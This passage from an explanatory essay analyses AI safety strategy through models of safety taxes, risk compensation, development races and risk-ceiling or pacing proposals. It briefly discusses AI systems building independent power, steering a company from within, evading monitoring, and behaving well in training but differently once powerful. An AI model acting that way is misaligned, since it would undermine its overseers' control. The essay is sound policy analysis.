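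Gan also finds that a pause can help even when nobody learns anything, if the supply of computing power keeps growing during it. Developers then resume with more computing power and pass through the most dangerous levels of capability faster. In this case, a twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to H while developers wait and subtracts 0.201 afterwards, which lowers a 75 percent risk by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause begins after about month 13, it adds more to H than it subtracts.

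This result assumes that each step is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushed steps are more dangerous, a burst of rapid progress after a pause could raise the risk. The same assumption may make ordinary slowdowns look worse than they are. If developers who rush skip tests or miss warning signs, slowing down also makes each step less dangerous.

### Risk from time and risk from progress

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar accounting to technology as a whole. They start with a world in which the hazard per year depends only on the level of technology. Moving twice as fast halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the cumulative hazard. Stopping is the worst choice, because people would face the current hazard every year forever, and a catastrophe would eventually happen.

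They illustrate this by imagining that the world went back to 1924. The risk in any given year might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If the century were repeated often enough, one of those standoffs would eventually go wrong.

Faster progress helps in this model only if technology eventually makes the world safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that this could happen because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Danger might then rise at first and fall later, and faster growth would bring the safe period sooner.

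They also consider danger that comes from each new experiment. If an experiment is equally risky whenever people do it, its timing doesn't affect the risk, and people can avoid the risk only by never doing it. If moving faster makes the experiments themselves more dangerous, the effect of speed on total risk is less clear. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high.

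None of this justifies speeding up AI alone. The result about time spent at each level requires every technology that affects the risk to speed up together, including the protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which only some of them speed up. The hazard rate is A multiplied by x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² because safety policies and tools improve independently of A. If A stays at its starting level of 1, the cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is about 37 percent. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance is about 14 percent. If A grows in proportion to 1 + t, or faster, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

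The case for slowing AI therefore depends on what makes safety improve. If safety improves over time, as x does, slower capability growth gives it time to catch up. But a slowdown doesn't make any capability level safer if safety improves only when capabilities do, and it exposes people to the danger for longer. This also applies to the two-clock race, where slowing c helps only if s falls by a smaller proportion than c.

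### How the advice changes as safety work advances

The two kinds of model differ most in how they treat the last stretch of safety work. The table uses the earlier background risk of 0.1 percent a year. In the binary columns, the AI risk is 10 percent until a known solution date and zero afterwards. In the graded columns, it falls continuously at a rate of 10 percent a year. The gains are in percentage points and apply if people deploy as soon as the one-year delay ends.

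| State of safety work | Binary: best plan | Binary: gain from a one-year delay | Graded: best plan | Graded: gain from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far off (solution in 120 years, or AI risk of 10%) | Deploy now | −0.1 | Wait 23 years | 0.9 |
| Close (solution in 5 years, or AI risk of 3%) | Wait 5 years | −0.1 | Wait 11 years | 0.2 |
| Nearly complete (solution in 1 year, or AI risk of 1%) | Wait 1 year | 9.9 | Deploy now | 0 |

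## Can safety be solved once and shared, or must every developer keep paying for it?

A fixed threshold, D, fits a problem that people need to solve only once. But stronger AI systems may need more safety work than weaker ones, so a safety stock large enough for this year's models could be too small for next year's. In that case, the threshold rises with capability, and developers have to keep adding to the stock as long as they build stronger systems.

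### Safety tax functions

Researchers talk about solving alignment, but also about paying a safety tax, the extra cost of building a system safely. The two ideas seem to conflict, because people can stop paying for a problem once they have solved it. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) puts both on one graph of the safety level needed at each level of capability.

In a once-and-done problem, the curve rises until people find a solution and then stays flat. Fire-resistant materials, for example, also protect buildings much larger than the ones their inventors had in mind. In an ongoing problem, the curve keeps climbing, as in computer security, where each advance in computing gives attackers new opportunities. Many problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals but still reduce efficiency a little, and individual security flaws often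 have clean fixes even though security as a whole is an ongoing problem.

Cotton-Barratt measures safety and capability by the total money or labour spent on each, so the tax is the ratio of safety spending to capability spending. The table gives three invented examples. In the once-and-done case, people need a $5 billion solution by the time capability spending reaches $10 billion. The mixed case adds a running cost of 1 percent of capability spending from then on. In the ongoing case, the tax is always 10 percent.

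| Total spent on capabilities | Once-and-done: safety needed | Mixed: safety needed | Ongoing: safety needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.1 billion (10%) | $0.1 billion (10%) | $0.1 billion (10%) |
| $10 billion | $5 billion (50%) | $5.1 billion (51%) | $1 billion (10%) |
| $100 billion | $5 billion (5%) | $6 billion (6%) | $10 billion (10%) |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion (0.5%) | $15 billion (1.5%) | $100 billion (10%) |

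The once-and-done problem costs the least in the end, but it is more dangerous for developers who will never spend more than 10 percent on safety. They would always be safe in the ongoing case, but in the once-and-done case they would be in danger while capability spending rose from $10 billion to $50 billion.

For this reason Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate. A peak of 0.1 percent would be fairly easy to manage, while one requiring a thousand times as much spending on safety as on capabilities would need "very serious coordination". He guesses that suddenness is the second most important factor, because after a large jump in capabilities almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while. A short peak may be easier to pay for than a long one. The long-run level also matters, because competition eventually has time to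 wear down any voluntary spending.

He expects the cost of safety to peak midway through the development of most technologies. A weak technology needs little safety work. A mature one leaves only the running cost of safety, because researchers have nothing important left to discover. In between, developers have to pay for both research and running costs.

A single curve treats every combination of safety and capability as either safe or unsafe, so Cotton-Barratt also draws contours, each showing the safety spending that would keep the risk at a given level. If the world will spend only a certain amount on safety, the contours show what risk it is accepting. They are close together when engineers understand a problem well and are only adding backups, and far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is, which may be true of AI. If everyone knew the exact threshold at each capability level,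 the contours would merge into one line, as in the pure binary model.

### Where the peak may fall for AI

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, guesses that the safety tax will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks roughly human-level systems would struggle to build an independent power base, or to steer an AI company from within while its staff were watching for it. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of how to align it. The middle period is dangerous partly because AI may have automated capabilities research but not safety research, since progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

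AI can also lower the safety tax on later systems if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research. If it helps companies and countries reach agreements, they may be able to spend more on safety. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in any of this, but he thinks people should prepare for the tax's peak by laying the political groundwork for high safety spending.

Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to be low in the long run, but this depends on AI systems being good at questions that nobody can yet test. One reader doubted they would be, and gave only a 30 to 40 percent chance that superintelligent AI would be philosophically competent by default, even if it did what its developers intended. Cotton-Barratt replied that designing safe successors requires a more limited skill, reasoning well about questions that have factual answers but can't be settled by experiment. Developers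 could train for that skill on toy problems whose answers they already know.

Even if misalignment were completely solved, preventing other dangers would still require spending. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI could cause catastrophes at many stages, including long after the first AGI. For example, people might gradually hand over power to AI systems that each behave as intended, or a small group might use an aligned system to seize power.

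### The safety range and the capability frontier

Carlsmith describes the same relationship from a developer's point of view in the third essay of a series on solving the alignment problem. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. The developer's safety range extends to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range, by extending the range through safety research or by holding back the frontier. Both approaches require it to measure the frontier and the range accurately.

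The safety range is the highest capability that a given safety stock covers, found by reading the tax graph in the other direction. In the ongoing example above, each extra $1 billion of safety work extends the range by $10 billion of capability spending. In the once-and-done example, $4.9 billion of safety work gives a range of less than $10 billion, and another $0.1 billion removes the limit.

Each developer has its own range and frontier, so one can stay within its range while another exceeds its own. But published research, shared tests and better defences against rogue AI extend everyone's range. Carlsmith acknowledges that a single range leaves out differences in the probability of disaster. If risk is graded, a developer's range depends on how much risk it tolerates, so a bolder developer has a wider range than a cautious one with the same knowledge.

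### What developers can copy

If a safety solution is complete and costs almost nothing to use, every developer can copy it. Even selfish developers gain nothing by leaving it out, because they don't want their own AI to kill them. Developers no longer have to trade safety for speed, and a single government or company could pay for the research on everyone's behalf. In the once-and-done example, the total cost is $5 billion whether three developers use the solution or thirty.

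Developers can share research in the mixed example too, but each still has to pay the 1 percent running cost. A developer that avoids it gains a small advantage over the others. Developers may also reject a solution that takes months to install, or one from a rival they suspect of trying to slow them down.

When safety is a matter of degree, each developer has to decide how much is enough. It can use a shared safety improvement to build the same system at lower risk or a stronger system at the same risk as before. The second response is an example of what economists call risk compensation, the idea that people take more risks when their equipment is safer.

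### How risk compensation works

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, applies the same reasoning to an AI lab. People outside the lab first do an amount S of safety work. The lab then chooses a capability level, C, and everyone survives with probability e^(−C/S). Survival is worth C + k to the lab, where k is the value of life without AI, and catastrophe is worth 0. The lab therefore maximises

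(C + k) e^(−C/S).

One more unit of capability raises the value of survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The lab stops when the two are equal, which is at C = S − k. (If S is less than k, it builds nothing.) The chance of survival is then

e^(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is zero, the lab thinks life without AI is no better than extinction. The chance of survival is then 37 percent however much safety work people do, because the lab doubles its capability when safety work doubles. If k is positive, which Trammell considers more typical, extra safety work makes survival less likely. The lab would build nothing while AI was very dangerous, but it starts once safety work has reduced the danger.

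The table assumes that k is 1. In the last two columns, the lab has no use for a capability level above 3.

| Safety work, S | Capability with no limit | Chance of survival | Capability with a limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

When S rises from 2 to 4, the lab raises its capability above 1, and the chance of survival falls from 61 to 47 percent. If the lab had left its capability at 1, the chance would have risen to 78 percent. The lab is better off by its own standards, because its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9, but people who don't share the benefits, or who care more about survival, are worse off.

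Once the lab has reached the limit, more safety work reduces the risk as one would normally expect. Trammell sees the same pattern in aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes than there are today. Once planes were safe enough to be popular, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, because airlines and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

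Safety work can therefore do more harm than good if people value life without AI and safety concerns are keeping the lab far below the level of capability it would otherwise choose. If the lab is already close to that level, it offsets only part of the gain in safety, and it offsets none of it until it has had time to react. Trammell thinks the offset is usually partial, and thought in 2024 that safety concerns were not yet holding AI developers back much. That could change if developers became able to build systems with enormous benefits and large risks.

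One reader agreed that developers were showing little restraint, and added that much technical safety work also gives people a shared picture of the danger. This makes the least worried developer less likely to press ahead alone. A false picture has the opposite effect. If the lab believes that people have done twice as much safety work (S) as they have, it chooses a capability of 2S − k instead of S − k. With S at 4, k at 1 and no limit on capability, it builds up to 7 instead of 3, and the chance of survival falls from 47 to 17 percent.

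Risk compensation is harmless in a binary model where the lab knows the safety range. Every system inside the range is safe and every system beyond it is fatal, so the lab builds up to the edge and stops. More safety work still leads it to build stronger systems, but everyone survives. Risk compensation becomes dangerous when the lab misjudges the edge, or when there is no clear edge and the lab accepts some risk in return for more capability.

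Trammell suggests that, other things equal, safety researchers should prefer work on systems that developers will deploy anyway over work that mainly helps with much stronger systems that developers are holding back. There are also good reasons to work on the strongest systems; for example, fewer people may be doing so.

### A technique that tempts the least careful actor

Binder warns that a safety technique could tempt a threatened government to deploy superintelligence early, which would be an example of risk compensation. In his figures, such a government accepts an AI risk of about 9 percent, while humanity should wait until the risk falls to about 1 percent.

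Suppose the risk is 18 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and that in five years an international agreement will forbid deployment until the risk reaches 1 percent. When the agreement takes effect, the risk is still about 11 percent, so the government has not deployed. If a researcher instead publishes a technique today that halves the risk to 9 percent, the government deploys at once, and everyone faces a 9 percent risk instead of a 1 percent risk.

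If a better technique cut the risk from 18 to 0.9 percent, the government would also deploy at once, but humanity as a whole would then want to deploy too. The harm comes only from techniques that lower the risk enough for the government to deploy but not enough for humanity as a whole to want deployment. Trammell notes that Guest and colleagues (2023) call this the "dangerous valley problem".

Without the agreement, the government would have deployed at 9 percent anyway, so the argument for keeping a partial technique secret depends on whether someone can restrain the government later.

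### Safety as a level that each team chooses

Competition gives developers another reason to turn safety gains into speed, but how strongly they do so depends on how a model represents safety. In the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its own safety level, s, and gives up speed to raise it. Safety knowledge doesn't accumulate, and teams can't share it. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team chooses

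s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much capability matters for winning compared with skipping precautions. The enmity between teams, e, is 1 if they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster and 0 if they don't mind who wins.

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own capability than when they know nothing about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows either capability, and 67 percent if each knows only its own or both know both. With half as much enmity, the risk is 0 if neither team knows either capability, 56 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them too.

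Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a safety technique that all the teams can share, but their equations can be extended to include one. Suppose a free technique adds 0.1 to every team's chance of success. The teams still stop cutting precautions when the chance of success falls to μ/(en), so each cuts its own precautions by 0.1 and the risk stays the same. With five teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the chance of disaster stays at 80 percent until the shared technique adds more than 0.2. A technique that adds 0.5 lowers it to 50 percent, and one that adds 1 removes it.

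The risk in this model is graded, but competition creates a threshold below which shared safety work has no benefit. A technique that lets teams take precautions with less delay avoids this problem. If precautions slowed every team down half as much as they do now, five teams would raise their safety level from 0.2 to 0.4 and the risk would fall to 60 percent. The results about enmity, information and the number of teams all depend on safety slowing teams down. If a complete solution caused no delay, every team would use it and none of those factors would matter.

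### Safety as a chance that grows with time

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, treats alignment as all-or-nothing, with a chance of success that rises with research time. After a time τ, the chance of perfect alignment is p = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. Two players compete to deploy AGI first. The leader pays a cost, I, and wins a prize, V, if the AGI is aligned. If it is misaligned, both players lose D. When the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

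- Leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − p)D

A player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect the choice. Each player prefers to lead whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is. If p is 80 percent, V is 10, I is 1 and D is 100, leading is worth −13 and following is worth −20. Both players therefore rush to deploy, although both would be better off if nobody did.

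Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 1.25 to about 26, and if D were 1,000 it would run to about 251, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. The players could eliminate the region by sharing the prize, but they would have to guarantee the follower about 49 percent.

The cancellation doesn't depend on the exact curve for p, but it does depend on uncertainty about alignment. If both players knew that deployment would fail, leading would only make a player worse off, so neither would deploy. If they knew it would succeed, there would be no risk of catastrophe. A sharp threshold that everyone could see would therefore eliminate the suicide region, which exists only while players are unsure whether deployment is safe.

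The cancellation also requires both players to have the same chance of success. A player that thinks its own AGI is more likely to be aligned has an extra reason to lead, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With D at 100, a player that gives its own AGI an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's 70 percent would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Sharing safety methods, even imperfect ones, could reduce this premium because players would have less reason to think they were safer than their rivals.

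The most doubtful assumption is that the rival will deploy if a player waits. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this is far from certain, and that a country's own choices affect whether its rivals race. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which players decide whether to start racing at all, and mutual restraint is stable if misalignment would do enough harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep adjusting their speed as the safety threshold rises, and high risk also rules out perpetual racing. A large shared danger can therefore deter a race if players can hold back together, but not if each expects the other to deploy immediately.

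### Safety as accumulated knowledge

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models safety as a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard rate. Three labs each choose how much computing power to spend on capability research, while their spending on safety research stays fixed. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the labs could choose a common speed for their joint benefit, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the prize for arriving early, which one lab can win from another but which is worth nothing extra to the group. Each racing lab also counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk, while the common speed takes 69 months and carries a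 6 percent risk. (The speed and risk of the race are assumptions, because Gan set the strength of competition to produce them.)

Labs in this model offset part of any safety gain. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept spending 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they raise that share to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. For larger improvements, the labs cancel roughly 30 percent of the gain.

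Labs also race harder if safety research becomes 25 percent less productive, which raises the risk to 89 percent. A lab slows down when waiting would remove a lot of hazard. Waiting removes little when researchers learn slowly, or so fast that little hazard remains.

Gan uses the model to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If it led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs would put the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall to 54 percent. If the labs also kept to a common speed, the risk would fall to 4 percent.

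These results depend on safety knowledge accumulating over time. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even labs that acted together would not slow down.

Sharing capability findings has a different effect from sharing safety findings. If every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research created. In Gan's model, the labs would then slow to the common speed without any rule requiring it. In practice, labs might publish late or keep some research private, which would restore part of the race. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the labs published.

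## What happens when graded risk is governed by a fixed limit?

Governments or companies could restrain a race by setting a limit on risk that no developer may exceed. Such a limit creates a threshold even if safety work lowers risk smoothly, because a developer is either within the limit or over it.

Suppose a model would have a hazard rate of h a month without any safety knowledge, and the safety stock, S, multiplies this by e^(−S), as in Gan's hazard function. If a rule forbids any hazard above a ceiling, c, the developer may run the model only if

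S ≥ ln(h/c).

With h at 8 percent a month and the ceiling c at 1 percent, the developer needs a stock of safety knowledge of about 2.08, enough to halve the hazard three times. The developer may not run the model with a stock of 2.0, which leaves a hazard of 1.08 percent, but may run it with a stock of 2.1, which leaves 0.98 percent, although the danger is almost the same. Halving the ceiling always adds 0.69 to the required stock, so going from 1 percent to 0.5 takes as much extra safety knowledge as going from 2 percent to 1.

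If the rule also sets a latest acceptable date, the problem takes the form of the binary model, with ln(h/c) as the threshold D and the latest date as the deadline T. Success means reaching the threshold by the deadline. This shows only that the developer kept the rule, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline together

Gan calculates whether a regulator could promise both in the 18-month scenario from earlier sections. The deadline comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped advancing. No level of capability may therefore arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The calculation has five steps:

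1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Dividing the hazard by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings, which is a safety stock of 4.05.
3. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity (the one at which a month of ordinary research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard). The 5.8 halvings then take at least 17.2 months.
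4. The time available is 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay.
5. Since 17.2 is 0.57 of 30, safety research must be at least 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value. Below that, no policy can keep both promises.

In the binary model, people don't know how much safety they need. When graded risk has a fixed ceiling, the hazard and the ceiling determine the required stock of safety, and the main unknown is how fast research can build it. A regulator who sees a 30 percent chance that research productivity is below 0.57 has to accept at least a 30 percent chance of breaking one of the promises.

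Even a regulator who keeps both may not make the world safe. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. Gan notes that a limit on the cumulative hazard would cap the total risk directly, although research would still have to produce enough protection before the deadline.

### Learn first, then replay

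The minimum of 0.57 is too optimistic because it leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan therefore also proposes a workable policy called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't advance capabilities. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

The lab's computing power quadruples during the year of waiting, so capability research that would have taken half of the total takes only an eighth in the second phase. The lab can put the other seven eighths into safety research and keep learning almost as fast as it did during the wait.

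Under this policy, the lab keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. The policy needs a productivity above 0.57 mainly because the lab is still advancing when it reaches the final model. Step hazard then doubles the danger, so one more halving is needed and the required stock rises to 4.74. At a productivity of 0.69, the year of waiting supplies 1.96 of this stock and the 18 months of development supply 2.78. Gan's results don't show whether some other policy would succeed between 0.57 and 0.69.

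At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the original full-speed scenario. The hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end, so the total risk is far below the 77 percent maximum. Customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, 7.5 months of learning would be enough and customers would lose only 4.1 percent.

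All of these numbers depend on assumed inputs. Gan relied on the AI Futures Project's guesses, and also chose how steeply danger rises with capability and how much research gains from extra computing power. Gan then set the ceiling so that a lab slowing down just enough to obey it would finish exactly a year late.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, with the same ceiling and research productivity, the final hazard would be about 12 times the ceiling instead of 57. The shortest possible learning time would then be 10.5 months, and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to 0.35. If the risk stayed at 75 percent but the ceiling were 1 percent a month for each company, the minimum would rise to 0.64. If half of the early knowledge stopped working as capabilities rose, learn-then-replay would require research productivity above the fitted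 value.

### What the current proposals limit

The AI Futures Project's example cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month limits risk directly. The project derives the cap from the 40 percent total risk that it thinks the US could reach while staying ahead of China. Spread over 18 months and three companies, that total averages just under 1 percent per company per month. The project would set the maximum somewhat higher than this average because the later months are more dangerous.

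So the cap reflects what the project thinks the US could achieve alone, and the project calls it enormously high. For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash.

Anthropic's chief executive mainly proposes a limit measured in time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and postponed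 its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The 14 days could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude models might be enough to reach the capabilities he fears. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six of the proposed legal waits would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter if people and older models kept improving capabilities during the waits. Anthropic's commitment covers only capabilities research, so the company could still use a new model for safety research during the wait.

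In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's leaders, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A developer can always pass a limit by showing that its safeguards are good enough, so the limits' effect depends on who judges the safeguards and how strictly.

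Limiting capability also requires a way to measure it. Altman and Brockman point to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a basis for shared safety standards in an earlier post, which *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses. Developers would agree not to pass a given level until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

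Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but saw three problems with using perplexity as the measure. His main objection is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models improve through practice and feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored only 137 on a general measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

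Kaplan also thinks developers could, with almost no effort, make the measurement look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions Anthropic's further worry that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

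### How a limit changes the value of safety work

Suppose that on a fixed date, assessors will decide whether a developer may run the model from the opening example, which needs a safety stock of 2.08. The table shows what the developer gains by adding 0.1 to its stock before then.

| Safety stock before the extra work | Monthly hazard before and after | Permission before and after |
|---|---|---|
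| 1.0 | 2.94% → 2.66% | No → no |
| 2.0 | 1.08% → 0.98% | No → yes |
| 3.0 | 0.40% → 0.36% | Yes → yes |

Permission to run a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars, so a developer just short of the limit has a very strong reason to do a little more safety work. A developer far short of the limit gains nothing by that date from a little more work, and one that has already met the limit has no reason to do more except its own interest in avoiding a catastrophe.

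If the developer can apply again later, early safety work is no longer wasted, because it helps the developer meet the limit sooner. At Gan's fastest rate of learning, adding 0.1 to the stock shortens the wait by about 13 days, however far away the limit is. The incentive still weakens once the developer has met the limit. The AI Futures Project warns that its risk cap would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low but might not reward research that helps only in the long run.

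Legal liability could preserve some of the incentive. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports this argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A series of rising limits could also help, because a developer that has passed one soon has to prepare for the next.

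Developers under a risk ceiling can also use better safety to move faster. Suppose the ceiling is 5 percent a month, the current model's state hazard is 2 percent a month, and the next advance carries a step hazard of 0.3. The developer can spread that step hazard over ten months at 3 percent a month, for a cumulative hazard of 0.5 from both sources. If new safety methods halve both kinds of hazard, the developer can finish in 3.75 months while staying at the ceiling. The cumulative hazard then falls to about 0.19, and the total risk falls from 39 to 17 percent.

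The total risk would have been 22 percent if the developer had kept to its original ten months, so in this case speeding up lowers the total risk. The benefit could disappear if rushing made the advance itself more dangerous.

### Errors near the line

Nobody can measure existential risk precisely. The AI Futures Project would give its assessors the same access as employees and take a weighted average of their estimates. It admits that the estimates would be subjective and that companies would press assessors to lower them.

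Suppose the ceiling on hazard is 1 percent a month and an estimate can be wrong by up to a factor of two. The error can change the decision only if the true hazard is between 0.5 and 2 percent. A developer with a true hazard of 4 percent, for example, fails even if assessors halve it. Within the range, an underestimate can let a developer run a model that breaks the rule, and an overestimate can block a model that obeys it. Developers that narrowly pass are also more likely than others to have received an estimate that was too low.

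Persuasion is most tempting in the same range. A developer just over the ceiling could persuade the assessors to lower their estimate by a tenth, or it could raise its safety stock by about 0.1. Either would get it permission, but only raising the safety stock would reduce the danger.

A regulator can allow for errors in risk estimates by setting a stricter ceiling. Halving the ceiling protects against estimates that are half the true risk, but in Gan's scenario it adds at least 2.9 months of research with all computing power devoted to safety. That could be too much if the permitted delay is only a year.

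### Fixing the delay instead of the risk

A regulator could avoid measuring risk by fixing the length of a pause instead of setting a ceiling on the monthly hazard. The risk would then depend on how productive safety research turns out to be, whereas under a ceiling the length of the delay would vary. Gan compares this choice to the one between a pollution tax, which fixes the cost of polluting and lets the amount vary, and a quota, which does the reverse.

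The table compares Gan's ceiling with a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario, during which safety research continues at its usual rate. The delays come from Gan's simulations, and the risks come from applying Gan's formula for a pause to a world where the risk at full speed is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Delay under the pause | Risk of catastrophe with the pause |
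|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 months | 12 months | 40% |
| Half the fitted value | 25 months | 12 months | 57% |
| A quarter of the fitted value | 52 months | 12 months | 67% |

If safety research is half as productive as hoped, a regulator with a fixed ceiling on risk must either let a rival catch up or relax the ceiling. A regulator who instead sets a pause of fixed length stays on schedule but accepts a much higher risk, perhaps without knowing it.

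A pause can also reduce the total risk greatly and still break a monthly ceiling. The year of intensive safety research described earlier lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent at the fitted productivity. But if the lab then returns to its usual level of safety research, the hazard still climbs to about 0.13 a month by the end, more than twice Gan's ceiling. The lab would have to pause for 17.2 months to stay under it. (This matches the minimum learning time only by coincidence.)

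Gan also compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule, where possible, so that it caused a year of delay. A pause that moved research computing power to safety lowered the risk by 21 to 68 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranged from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24. It can raise the risk when researchers learn little, because it holds developers back mainly near the end, when waiting is most dangerous.

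## Does AI alignment behave like a threshold or like a slope?

Arguments about whether alignment is binary often mix a question about outcomes with a question about probability. The first is whether a partly aligned AI would give people a partly good future. The second is whether more safety work makes catastrophe steadily less likely.

### Would a partly aligned AI be partly good?

In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject their reputation for treating alignment as all-or-nothing. They think an AI's values don't have to be perfect for the future to be excellent, and that designers who knew what they were doing could in principle build in some tolerance for error. But they also think a partly aligned superintelligence would probably still cause a catastrophe, even if its values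 only narrowly missed the target.

Their main reason is that alignment isn't a single scale. Another supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, argues that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent nice. Its values might lead to humane behavior in training but very different behavior once it can reshape the world. An AI might also have a few drives that resemble human ones, such as some version of the wish to conserve nature. It could then preserve humans in an edited form it preferred, much as many nature lovers would edit out mosquitoes that kill children.

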